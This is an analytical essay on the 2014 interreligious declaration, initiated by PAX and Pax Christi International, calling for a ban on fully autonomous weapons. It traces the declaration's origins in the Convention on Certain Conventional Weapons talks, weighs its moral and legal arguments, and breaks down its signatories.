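# The 2014 Interreligious Declaration Calling for a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons

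## Where the declaration came from

The Interfaith Declaration in support of a ban on fully autonomous weapons is a one-page appeal in which religious leaders, faith groups and faith-based organisations ask governments to join the international debate on these weapons and work towards banning them. The Dutch peace organisation PAX started it in 2014 with the Catholic movement Pax Christi International, and PAX (2014) announced it as an "interreligious declaration". The two organisations launched it at the United Nations in Geneva on 13 November 2014, when it had more than 70 signatories.

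### The weapon

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. *Deadly Decisions*, a policy paper for PAX (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014), adds that the weapon's software searches for targets and picks one, rather than simply following a set path to a target someone chose beforehand. Campaigners call these weapons killer robots, while diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). States have not agreed on an exact definition.

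A remotely piloted drone differs from a fully autonomous weapon because a person still decides whether to fire. A group of Nobel Peace laureates pointed out, in a statement printed by Common Dreams (2014), that a drone may fly thousands of miles by itself but needs people at computer screens to release its weapons. It would become a fully autonomous weapon if its operators left the choice of target to its software.

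Some weapons already in service in 2014 were close to fully autonomous. Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun respond automatically to incoming rockets and missiles, with little or no human oversight. Ekelhof and Struyk nevertheless place them outside the category, noting that such systems often work in a structured environment. As examples of where the technology was heading, they cite the British Taranis and the American X-47B, unarmed experimental combat aircraft then in testing. This definition probably also helped politically, since a ban would not require any state to scrap weapons it already owned.

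### The treaty and its consensus rule

The diplomatic setting was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) gives the treaty's full title, which refers to conventional weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". The treaty had 117 member states in November 2013, according to Just Security (2013), a forum on national security law. Any deal reached there would include the governments whose agreement mattered most, because the United States, Russia, China, Israel and the United Kingdom all belonged to the treaty, and these were the five countries that campaigners named as moving towards autonomous weapons.

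A ban would also need the consent of every CCW member, because the CCW decides by consensus. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Substantive Talks on Killer Robots Must Continue* (2014) explains that in November 2014 even a decision to hold more talks required that no nation object. A reluctant state gives up little by agreeing to a few more days of discussion, so the rule tends to produce further talks more easily than binding law. Nine years later, Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) complained that a few states with the biggest militaries had blocked action year after year.

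In 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them. Human Rights Watch (2013), which had helped bring about the protocol, cited this precedent as proof that states could agree on a pre-emptive ban.

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. The following month Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against the weapons that did much to set the terms of the debate. The public launch came in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 organisations had met there to plan strategy. (The date in the declaration is 28 April. That looks like a slip, since the campaign's own launch release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental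 organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), carries the earlier date.)

By the campaign's launch, nine organisations sat on its steering committee. Human Rights Watch supplied the coordinator, Mary Wareham. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control brought in scientists and ethicists. Its chair, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, stressed that the campaign was concerned only with computer-directed weapons that could find and attack targets after being launched, not with self-willed "Terminator" machines. The Dutch member, IKV Pax Christi (later renamed PAX), had published a report on drones and military robots in May 2011, well before the campaign existed.

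Before any fully autonomous weapons existed, the campaign asked states to ban their development, production and use through an international treaty and national laws. Its launch release gave four main reasons: robots would lack the judgment that the law of war demands, nobody would clearly answer for what they did, rival states would enter an arms race, and leaders who risked fewer of their own soldiers would go to war more readily. The religious leaders were, in substance, signing up to the campaign's demand. The declaration calls for the same ban on development, production and use, and it repeats three of the four reasons, leaving out the arms race.

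In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council calling for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Between that month and November, 34 governments made their first public statements on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch.

### PAX and Pax Christi International

PAX grew out of two older bodies, Pax Christi and the Interkerkelijk Vredesberaad (Inter-church Peace Council, or IKV). French citizens started Pax Christi, a movement with Catholic roots, in the last days of the Second World War, and its Dutch branch dates from 1948. Nine denominations set up IKV in 1966 to study questions of war and peace. According to PAX's own history, the two have run a single organisation since 2006. The churches now behind IKV include Catholics, mainstream Protestants and Quakers, according to PAX's *Interkerkelijk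 Vredesberaad (IKV)*.

On 29 January 2014 the joint organisation shortened its name to PAX. In its announcement, PAX (2014) still described itself as a movement with roots in the Christian tradition and links to six churches. According to *Peace rebranded* (2014), in the British Catholic weekly The Tablet, the name was changed because its reference to Christ had reportedly hindered work with non-Christian organisations. The web page where PAX invited faith leaders to sign the declaration is dated three days after the renaming. There is no evidence that one caused the other, but an organisation that hoped for signatures from rabbis, imams and Buddhist monks had some reason to prefer the new name.

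Pax Christi International is a worldwide Catholic movement with more than thirty national sections and related organisations, according to PAX. Its Dutch branch, Pax Christi, oversees PAX together with IKV. PAX led the work on the declaration and collected the signatures, while Pax Christi International co-presented the result and could offer contacts in Catholic communities far beyond the Netherlands.

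Both had done this kind of work before. James Madison University lists PAX under the name "Dutch International Campaign to Ban Landmines". The Dutch group's part is easier to trace in the campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It co-founded the international Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. PAX's *Cluster Munitions* records that in December 2008, 94 countries signed a treaty banning the weapons.

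That earlier campaign also included an interfaith appeal. On 17 April 2008, a month before the treaty negotiations in Dublin, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh and Jain figures called for a ban in the USCCB's *Letter from Faith Leaders Calling for Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2008), which is on the website of the US Catholic bishops' conference. Archbishop Desmond Tutu of South Africa, who also signed the 2014 declaration, signed first. Other signatories included the president of Pax Christi Netherlands and two co-presidents of Pax Christi International. The key sentence is similar in both texts. In 2008 the signatories "raise our voices" by calling on all governments, and in 2014 they "raise our collective voice" to do so.

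The declaration resembled faith leaders' 2008 appeal against cluster bombs, except that there were no victims to speak for. Cluster bombs had maimed people over forty years, but fully autonomous weapons had not been built by 2014, so the whole appeal had to rest on what they would do if they were.

### From Busan to the first expert meeting

The World Council of Churches, a global fellowship of mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, was the first large religious body to back a ban. Its tenth assembly, held in Busan, South Korea, from 30 October to 8 November 2013, adopted the *Statement on the Way of Just Peace* (2013). The statement recommends that governments support a pre-emptive ban on "drones and other robotic weapons systems" that select and strike targets without human intervention. The proposed ban covers drones only "when operating in fully autonomous mode".

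Busan's influence on the declaration is hard to measure. Mines Action Canada, another founder of the campaign, described the declaration as building on the assembly's recommendation, and PAX cited Busan in its own advocacy. But the ban was one of six recommendations to governments, alongside climate targets and nuclear disarmament, and none of the tasks that the assembly separately set for the council itself concerned robotic weapons. The churches had a policy but no particular plan for promoting it, and PAX gave them a declaration to sign. The declaration does not mention Busan, perhaps because a Christian assembly was an awkward basis for a text that people of other faiths were also meant to sign.

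A week after the assembly closed, the CCW took up the subject. France held the chair, and on 11 November its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed three days of informal talks, which the members extended to four, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013). They adopted the plan on Friday 15 November, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013). Experts would meet in May 2014 to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, and the chair would write a report on his own responsibility. The mandate was thin and did not commit members to negotiate anything, but it came less than seven months after the campaign went public.

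The laureates issued their statement on 12 May 2014, the day before that meeting opened. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) counted 20 signatories, including six organisations and 14 individual winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, one of whom was Tutu. Common Dreams lists only five organisations. The campaign's later account, *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014), includes the Pugwash Conferences, a disarmament group of scientists, which is probably the sixth. The laureates endorsed the campaign's goal by name and called it "unconscionable" to expand research on machines that could kill without human intervention. They also complained that until the campaign began, the debate had been confined almost entirely to scientists, ethicists, lawyers and soldiers. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 prize for her work against landmines, delivered the statement to the diplomats in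 Geneva.

Eighty-six states took part in the meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' review of the year, *2014* (2014), and UN Geneva (2014) reported record attendance. The states took no decisions. The meeting was useful to religious campaigners because its agenda included a session on ethics. Human Rights Watch (2014) reported that CCW members discussed for the first time whether machines should be allowed to take a human life. The German delegation warned against a society that gets used to weapons "deciding life and death". Faith leaders could expect a hearing on the ethical question, though they have no special authority on sensors or targeting software.

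### Opening, release and authorship

The declaration was open for signature long before most people heard of it; PAX's invitation to sign, *Interfaith declaration* (2014), is dated 1 February 2014. The next dated evidence is a talk that Miriam Struyk, who led PAX's work on the subject, gave on 15 May at a side event to the first expert meeting. In *Side event Killer Robots at CCW, May 15 2014*, Struyk (2014) said that PAX had "recently initiated an interfaith letter" and would spend the coming months collecting as many signatures as possible. She mentioned positive reactions from Tutu and other bishops, from Quakers and from Islamic groups.

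"Recently" is a slightly odd word for something three and a half months old. The date on a web page is also weaker evidence than a dated speech, because editors can change a page after posting it. The collection more likely began in February, but the first dated statement by a named person confirming that it was under way is from May.

The formal release followed in the week of 13 November 2014, when CCW members were about to decide whether to continue the talks in 2015. PAX had been publicly asking for signatures for months, and it could now present a list of names when one might be useful. Signing continued after the release. Before the second expert meeting, in April 2015, the World Council of Churches was urging national and local religious leaders to sign, and the list in PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) runs to 12 May of that year.

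The declaration has no named author. None is listed on the copy of the *Interfaith Declaration in support of a ban on fully autonomous weapons* made available by Brot für die Welt, a German Protestant aid agency that signed it. In an article for the agency, also titled *Interfaith Declaration in support of a ban on fully autonomous weapons*, Dieterich credits PAX with initiating the appeal, which does not necessarily mean that PAX wrote it.

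The best clue to who wrote the declaration is its overlap with *Deadly Decisions*. In both texts, the new technology changes "the very identity" of who fights wars and can "shift risks away from a nation's own soldiers". Both also use the phrase "accountability gap". The shared phrasing makes it very likely that PAX staff wrote the declaration, or at least worked from the same notes, but it does not identify Ekelhof or Struyk as the drafter. It also does not show which text came first. Struyk said in mid-May that PAX had "just issued" the paper, so if the declaration was online in February, *Deadly Decisions* may have borrowed from it.

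PAX also produced a factsheet to go with the declaration. Mines Action Canada and the World Council of Churches both pointed readers to it, but it no longer seems to be online. It may have included the organisers' own account of why they wanted religious leaders in particular.

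## What the text says and how its arguments hold up

The text that PAX circulated has three headed parts. "The issue" describes the weapons and objects to them on moral grounds, "Our objections" covers civilians, legal responsibility and the likelihood of war, and "Our commitment" addresses governments. Nearly all of it could have come from a secular organisation, since it cites no scripture or doctrine and the only phrase with a religious ring is "the sacredness of life". (José Henríquez of Pax Christi International gave religious grounds separately, in a speech.) The omission was probably deliberate, because a rabbi or a Buddhist monk would have found it hard to sign a page of quotations from the Gospels. Without appeals to religious authority, the arguments have to be judged on the same terms as anyone else's.

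### Machines and the decision to kill

The Interreligious Declaration first objects on moral grounds, stating that a decision over life and death "should never be made by a machine" and that robotic warfare is "an affront to human dignity". The term "robotic warfare" is loose, since it would also cover remotely piloted drones, which the rest of the text does not oppose. Because "never" allows no exceptions, the objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong person.

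Greece raised that case at the second CCW expert meeting, in April 2015. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the campaign's account of the meeting, the Greek delegation asked "for the sake of argument" what legal basis a ban would have if the weapons could fully comply with the law of war. The delegates were uneasy about leaving such decisions to machines, but the only legal principle they could think of was the Martens Clause, which appeals to public conscience, and they doubted that it was enough. The dignity argument is therefore the least affected by better technology, but it also has the least support in existing law.

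One objection is that machines don't decide anything. Israel told the meeting that the weapons would "operate as designed and programmed by humans". Heller (2023) makes a similar argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* against the idea that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human. On this view, a person has already decided which kinds of people and objects the weapon will attack, and the machine only carries out that decision.

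Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that the objection never required a machine to decide as a person does. The machine takes over a role that a person used to fill, and whoever programmed it cannot know exactly whom it will kill. Heller had pointed out that soldiers sometimes do not know either. In "reconnaissance by fire," troops shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding, without identifying anyone. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who does this still understands what it means to take a life.

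The harder objection is that a ban on grounds of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Canada asked in April 2015 about "the dignity of those whose lives could be saved". Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds it ethically problematic to reject the weapons in that situation, and complains that critics never explain how a human presence at each killing makes war less brutal.

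The complaint is fair if the appeal to dignity is meant to reduce deaths. It has less force against someone who believes, as many religious people do, that certain acts are wrong whatever they achieve. Such a person still has to justify the civilian deaths that would result from refusing to commit those acts, and the declaration offers no justification. It did not need one, because it also predicted that the weapons would put more civilians at risk.

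### Civilians and the law of war

That prediction rests on two rules of the law of war. Distinction requires fighters to attack only military targets, and proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The Interreligious Declaration says the weapons will be "unable to distinguish properly between combatants and civilians", will not understand "human motives and intentions" and cannot make sound judgments in a fast-changing battle. It makes these predictions without qualification, though the same page says nobody had yet built such weapons.

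CCW members spent the afternoon of 15 April 2015 on the legal questions. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists three speakers: William Boothby of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Eric Talbot Jensen of Brigham Young University, and Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Boothby and Jensen both argued that existing law was sufficient, and they rejected both a ban and a moratorium. They preferred to rely on the reviews required by Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful. Britain took the same position, and Welsh (2015) reported that its open opposition might block a new protocol.

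Lawand also wanted states to carry out reviews, but thought there were too many issues to leave to each government alone. China asked why states had created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 already existed. This was a good question, because a review can establish whether a weapon breaks the present rules, but not whether states should change them.

Steve Goose answered the two lawyers directly in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015). He said that distinction and proportionality "demand human judgment", which machines were unlikely ever to attain. He also recalled that military lawyers, including Boothby, had once called a ban on cluster munitions unnecessary and unachievable, but states adopted one in 2008. This was a good debating point about politics, but it does not show that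 a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

In the opening debate two days earlier, Israel's delegation had gone further than Boothby and Jensen, suggesting that "prudent employment" of the weapons might promote compliance with the law. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) describes the same hope among proponents today, who expect less harm to civilians and less suffering overall.

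In 2015 few governments were confident that machines could make the judgments the law requires. Germany did not think it would be technically possible. Britain listed ten questions that its targeting staff work through before an attack. It called the process "fundamentally based upon human judgment" and said that no current or foreseen technology could carry it out. Britain, a leading opponent of a ban, thus accepted much of the declaration's technical case. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015) expressed "serious doubts" that the weapons could comply with the law "in all but the narrowest of scenarios", though the ICRC was not then asking for a ban.

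The declaration's argument is weakest in those narrow scenarios. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction governs how armies use weapons and seldom makes a weapon itself unlawful. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may be unlawful near a building site but lawful where there are no civilians. The law even permits an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the target is military, the attacker has kept the harm as low as feasible, and the harm is not excessive.

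The law does not expect soldiers to read minds either. Someone who wants to surrender has to show it, for instance by laying down arms and raising both hands, and according to the article, machines can reliably recognise such signals. If so, the drafters' complaint about motives and intentions holds machines to a higher standard than the law sets for soldiers in the same position.

Heller makes much the same argument but accepts that some situations call for human judgment, such as when two boys are playing with toy guns. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this could take decades or never happen. This concession matters because the declaration's argument starts from wars fought "in populated areas". Goose thought it inconceivable that armies would confine such weapons to narrow roles once they had them.

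In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) doubts that anyone can properly compare autonomous weapons with humans. A test on sample data may not predict how a weapon will perform in the next battle, there are no good statistics on human targeting errors, and states have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon indiscriminate. These doubts count against confident claims on either side.

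The drafters' prediction was reasonable for a crowded city in 2014 but overstated as a rule for every weapon in every setting. The objection about distinction would not apply to a weapon that identified every target correctly. The objection about proportionality is harder to answer, because weighing a civilian's death against a military gain takes more than identifying targets. A commander could do that weighing before launch, but only if little was likely to change before the weapon struck.

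### Who answers for an unlawful killing

The Interreligious Declaration predicts that the weapons will at some point kill or injure civilians, and says "it seems that no one can be held accountable". A robot feels no guilt and cannot go to prison. A sentence later, the declaration drops the "seems" and states that the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander "cannot be held legally responsible".

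That claim is too strong, because a commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians has the criminal intent that a war crime requires. The state is also responsible. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that international law attributes the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, to the state, no matter who or what carried out the attack.

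The main difficulty is punishing individuals for deaths that nobody intended. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that in the Katanga case the court declined to extend liability to people who foresee a risk and accept it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), however, argues that a commander who activates the weapon remains responsible because he or she had a choice and could have foreseen mistakes. The argument is convincing about moral blame, but under Article 30 foreseeing a mistake is not enough to convict. *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) adds that modern AI is so unpredictable that users can remain ignorant of the risks even after an earlier civilian casualty.

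Heller replies that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank has made a mistake but committed no crime, so autonomous weapons make things worse only if they widen the gap. Bo accepts that the gap already exists but refuses to treat it as inevitable. Bo argues that calling a strike a mistake often hides failures by a whole chain of people who prepared it, and that AI lengthens the chain. Bo also warns against blaming the wrong person, since in some aviation accidents pilots were still held responsible after automated systems had taken over much of the control. No one had been prosecuted for war crimes involving autonomous weapons when Bo wrote, so these arguments remain theoretical.

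Some lawyers hope to close the accountability gap through command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want courts to recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates". Their case study is the war in Gaza, where Israel used the Lavender and Gospel systems to help generate targets. People still approved those targets, so the systems were not fully autonomous weapons.

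The proposal faces a basic obstacle because a machine cannot form criminal intent, so in the ordinary sense it commits no crime for which its commander could answer. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the doctrine makes the deficit worse.

The declaration identifies a real problem, but a ban is only one possible remedy. States could instead change their criminal law, for example by punishing commanders who recklessly deploy a weapon they do not understand. The argument also depends on the weapons making errors. If they made none, the only unlawful killings would be those that someone ordered, and states can already prosecute that person under existing law.

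### Easier wars

The declaration's fourth argument, made in a single sentence, is that leaders will go to war more readily if machines take the risks that their own soldiers now face. The obvious objection is that much other military equipment, including long-range missiles and piloted drones, also keeps soldiers out of danger, and most governments consider it their duty to protect their troops. In April 2015 the United States presented the lower risk to soldiers as an advantage of autonomous weapons, and suggested that the weapons might be useful in peacekeeping or in deterring human rights violations.

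Other delegations agreed with the drafters. Wareham records that Pakistan warned the weapons would encourage war, and that Palestine warned they would foster wars by making them easier. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control complained that the legal session had ignored the law on going to war. It feared that machines able to start attacks at high speed could cause conflicts that people would struggle to stop. Neither these speakers nor the drafters offered evidence of how leaders behave when their soldiers are safer.

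Still, this argument does not depend on the limits of 2014 technology, and greater accuracy might strengthen it. A government would face less resistance to starting a war if it could promise voters no casualties of its own and few among foreign civilians. Heller's case has a gap here because it compares soldiers and machines within a given battle. Machines could do less harm in every battle and still cause more deaths in total if there were many more battles.

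The declaration overlooks this point. It attributes the higher risk to civilians to "the nature of fully autonomous weapons", so its argument still depends on the disputed question of accuracy.

### "Do not yet exist"

The declaration's last argument is that states banned other weapons only after seeing their effects, but could still stop fully autonomous weapons before any army used them. It compares these weapons with the nuclear bomb, as something people will wish they had prevented.

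The historical claim is wrong, as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited that ban as a precedent in its press release of 13 November 2014, one paragraph after announcing the declaration. The error weakened the drafters' own case, because the lasers were the best available proof that a pre-emptive ban could work. (The wrong date for the campaign's launch is a smaller sign of hasty editing.)

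The precedent is limited, however, because a blinding laser is one kind of device with a specific effect, while autonomy is a capability that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, often through software. Jensen reminded the April 2015 session that states had abandoned proposals made a century earlier to ban submarines and the use of balloons as weapons platforms. Newton (2015), in *Back to the Future*, also questioned whether a pre-emptive ban would be effective and enforceable. Goose replied by citing the ban on blinding lasers, adding that opposition to it had at first been much stronger than anything he had yet seen over autonomous weapons.

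Even in 2014, the declaration's statement that the weapons "do not yet exist" depended on how they were defined. Britain told the 2015 meeting that they did not exist and might never exist. The ICRC, whose definition made no exception for systems already in service, replied in effect that some did exist, though most operated under tight constraints and human supervision. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* also notes that, on the usual broad definition, such weapons have been in service for decades, including the guns that navies use against incoming missiles. The declaration's statement is true only if one excludes those defensive systems, as PAX did.

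It has since become much harder to defend, even on PAX's terms. In August 2026 the Stop Killer Robots campaign itself wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that armies were now deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) calls them "no longer hypothetical" and reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

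The evidence that weapons steer themselves to a target is stronger than the evidence that they choose for themselves which people to kill. Bullfrog is a defence against aircraft, and automatic aiming is not the same as automatic firing. Heller cites a July 2024 New York Times report on a Ukrainian quadcopter that followed a man by itself, but only after it had locked on to him, and it is unclear from the quoted passage who chose him. Even so, it is no longer safe to base a ban on the premise that such weapons "do not yet exist".

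The argument for banning fully autonomous weapons before armies acquire them is out of date, because armies now have such weapons and reasons to keep them. This does not defeat the case for a ban, since states prohibited landmines and cluster munitions after decades of use.

### The request to governments

The declaration's demand is milder than the page leading up to it. The signatories ask every government to join the international debate and to "work towards a ban" on developing, producing and using the weapons. A government could meet the first request by sending a diplomat to Geneva. The second doesn't require governments to achieve a ban, or even to open negotiations.

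The word "pre-emptive" does not appear in this sentence. The declaration uses it only to describe what the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants. The declaration clearly supports that aim, since it was meant to stop the weapons before anyone used them, but its request to governments does not depend on it and could be repeated unchanged today.

The request names no treaty or deadline and gives no method for checking that states comply. It describes the weapons briefly near the top of the page but doesn't define them legally. These were serious omissions for anyone hoping to write a law. Welsh reported after the April 2015 meeting that the key definitions remained unclear, and India asked at what point gradual improvements turn an existing weapon into a new one that needs a review. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more optimistic. He told delegates that defining autonomy was straightforward,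 and that inspectors should be able to examine a weapon's hardware or software and judge whether it allowed meaningful human control. He did not settle how a state would let foreign inspectors see its targeting code, or what would stop it from installing different code after they left.

It is understandable that religious leaders left such matters to diplomats and engineers, and a more exact text would probably have attracted fewer signatures. It is more surprising that the signatories commit themselves to very little under the heading "Our commitment". They "raise our collective voice" and say that it is time to take a stand, but they do not promise to preach on the subject, lobby their own governments or keep church money out of companies that build the weapons.

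## Who signed it and who did not

By 12 May 2015, 107 people and 46 organisations had signed the declaration, according to a new count of PAX's list of that date. The list has 108 entries for individuals, but one bishop, Duleep de Chickera of Sri Lanka, appears twice in a row with his name in a different order. It has 30 entries for organisations, one of which covers 17 unnamed national sections of Pax Christi. The total is 153 signatories if each section counts separately, or 137 if the sections count as one.

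### The totals in circulation

When it launched the declaration, PAX counted "more than 70 religious leaders, representatives and faith based organisations". In its press release the same week, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described them as "more than 70 faith leaders". Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2014) referred to "70 faith leaders" alongside 275 scientists and 20 Nobel laureates. The two later descriptions omit the organisations but keep them in the total, so probably fewer than 70 individual leaders had signed by the launch.

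The figure of over 100 signatories matches the 2015 list but not the number at the launch. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch (2015) still wrote of "more than 70 prominent faith leaders", which was roughly right for the event it described but half a year out of date as a total.

Human Rights Watch (2018) gives a much higher figure of more than 160 faith leaders signing in 2014, but it cites PAX's launch announcement, which has the lower number. PAX kept the declaration open after May 2015, so a few more signatures could have taken the total past 160, though there seems to be no later list to confirm this. Even if the total is right, the year is wrong, and the 160 would have to include organisations unless dozens more individuals had signed.

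### Faiths and churches

Nearly all the individual signatories were Christians.

| Affiliation | People |
|---|---|
| Catholic, including the Chaldean church | 47 |
| Protestant, Anglican and other Christian | 53 |
| Orthodox | 2 |
| Unitarian Universalist | 2 |
| Buddhist | 1 |
| Jewish | 1 |
| Muslim | 1 |

A few signatories did not name a church, so the breakdown of Christians by denomination is approximate. Unitarian Universalism grew out of liberal Protestantism but does not require Christian belief.

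The Buddhist signatory is Halyale Wimalarathana Thero, a Theravada monk. The Jewish signatory is Rabbi Awraham Soetendorp, and the Muslim signatory is Sayed Jawad al-Khoei, secretary general of the Al-Khoei International Foundation, a Shia body. All three are listed with addresses in western Europe: Geneva, The Hague and, for al-Khoei's foundation, London. No individual Hindu, Sikh or Jain leader signed, although all three religions were represented in the 2008 appeal against cluster munitions.

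The organisations that signed add a little religious variety. Religions for Peace, the Global Network of Religions for Children and the Mexican movement Iglesias por la Paz all work across faiths. Zen Peacemakers Aotearoa is a Buddhist group in New Zealand. The World Hibakusha Exhibition, named after the survivors of the atomic bombings, and an Indian forum for peace and secularism have no obvious religious identity. Almost all the rest are Christian. Religions for Peace is the most important of the multi-faith bodies, but its entry lists only its secretary general, William Vendley, and there is no sign of whether he consulted its member communities.

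In 2018, Human Rights Watch described the signatories as representatives of "Buddhism, Catholicism, Islam, Judaism, Protestantism, and Quakerism". This is accurate, but three of the six are forms of Christianity, and the list does not show that Buddhism, Islam and Judaism had only one signatory each.

The declaration can fairly be called "interreligious" because PAX invited people of any faith to sign it, and the text was one that any of them could sign. But only a small number of its supporters were not Christian, so it would be misleading to read the word as a claim that the world's religions had jointly called for a ban.

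### Where the signatories lived

Of the 107 signatories, 21 were from the United States, more than from any other country. Six gave addresses in Mexico and five in New Zealand. The American signatures were politically useful because Human Rights Watch named the United States in November 2014 as one of six countries developing forerunners of fully autonomous weapons.

The declaration had few signatories in Britain, South Korea, Russia, China and Israel. The Catholic archbishop of Liverpool and the Al-Khoei Foundation signed in Britain, and Hyunju Bae, a professor in Busan, and the national council of YMCAs signed in South Korea. Russia had one signatory. The only person with an address in China was the head of a Catholic missionary society based in Hong Kong. Nobody gave an address in Israel, though the Latin patriarch of Jerusalem, Fouad Twal, and his predecessor, Michel Sabbah, both signed.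 A ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons needed the consent of these five governments and the United States, and few signatories outside the United States were well placed to lobby them.

Some of the senior signatories came from countries at war. Louis Sako, the Chaldean patriarch, was based in Iraq, where Islamic State had seized much of the north in 2014. The Anglican archbishop Daniel Deng Bul Yak and the retired Catholic bishop Paride Taban, both South Sudanese, also signed, as did Isingoma Henri, the Anglican archbishop of Congo. They knew what war does to civilians, so their support gave the declaration some of the weight that survivors had given the campaign against cluster bombs, although none of them had experience of fully autonomous weapons.

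### The organisers' own network

Pax Christi International collected signatures in an initiative that PAX coordinated, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2014). The list reflects Pax Christi's network of more than 115 groups. Twelve of the individuals are listed with a current or former post in Pax Christi, including nine of the 15 Catholic patriarchs, archbishops and bishops. Among those nine are the presidents of the British, Irish, Italian and French sections.

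Pax Christi International, its 17 sections and PAX also signed as organisations. Together with the twelve individuals, they make up 31 of the 153 signatories, or one in five. This was not improper, and PAX printed the affiliations openly. But the signature of a bishop who already presides over a peace movement is weaker evidence of wider concern than that of a bishop with no connection to it. At the launch, Miriam Struyk of PAX said the declaration "clearly shows" that worries about killer robots were "widely shared within society". The list of signatories cannot show that because people chose whether to join it, and the organisers' own signatures make it weaker evidence still.

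Leaders of Catholic religious orders were the other large group of signatories. Seven superiors general signed, including the heads of the Redemptorists, the Marist Brothers and the Vincentians. So did Carmen Sammut, president of the International Union of Superiors General, which brings together the leaders of women's orders. Ten signatories listed addresses in Rome. These orders run schools, missions and charities in many countries, so their leaders had more practical means of spreading the message than most bishops.

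### Signing for oneself or for an institution

The declaration is written in the name of "religious leaders, faith groups and faith-based organizations", and it does not distinguish between people who signed for themselves and those who signed for an institution. That distinction matters to a diplomat who wants to know how many believers the signatories represent.

Desmond Tutu, the declaration's best-known supporter, had great personal standing, but he had long since retired as archbishop of Cape Town and could not commit the Anglican church in South Africa to it. Ten of the 28 patriarchs, archbishops and bishops on the list were retired. Signatories still in office included Antje Jackelén, who led the Church of Sweden, and Andrew Dutney, president of the Uniting Church in Australia. A serving leader may also sign without a vote of the church's governing body, and the list does not show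 whether any church held one.

The clearest institutional support is in the separate section for organisations, which includes the Lutheran World Federation and the national councils of churches of the United States, India and Tonga. The entry for the World Council of Churches names its Commission of the Churches on International Affairs, which could rely on a policy from the Busan assembly.

Vakhtang Kipshidze, the only Russian on the list, appears as "Mr", with the Russian Orthodox Church (Moscow Patriarchate) beside his name but no post. The World Council of Churches mentioned that a Russian member of its international affairs commission had signed, and this must be Kipshidze. He may well have signed as a member of that commission. His signature is not evidence that the patriarch of Moscow, or the church as a body, wanted a ban.

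The less senior signatories included a Methodist pastor in Broken Arrow, Oklahoma, and a member of the Church of the Brethren in Quinter, Kansas. PAX listed them with the patriarchs under "religious leaders & representatives". They could speak for a congregation at most, but people like them might raise the subject with a member of Congress.

### How the list grew

At the launch, José Henríquez of Pax Christi International called the declaration "a start" and expected more signatures in the coming months. Partner organisations helped find them. Mines Action Canada asked all Canadian religious leaders and faith groups to sign, and offered the text in English and French. By May 2015 the list had only one person with a Canadian address, a missionary priest in Toronto, and two Canadian organisations, one Catholic and one Quaker.

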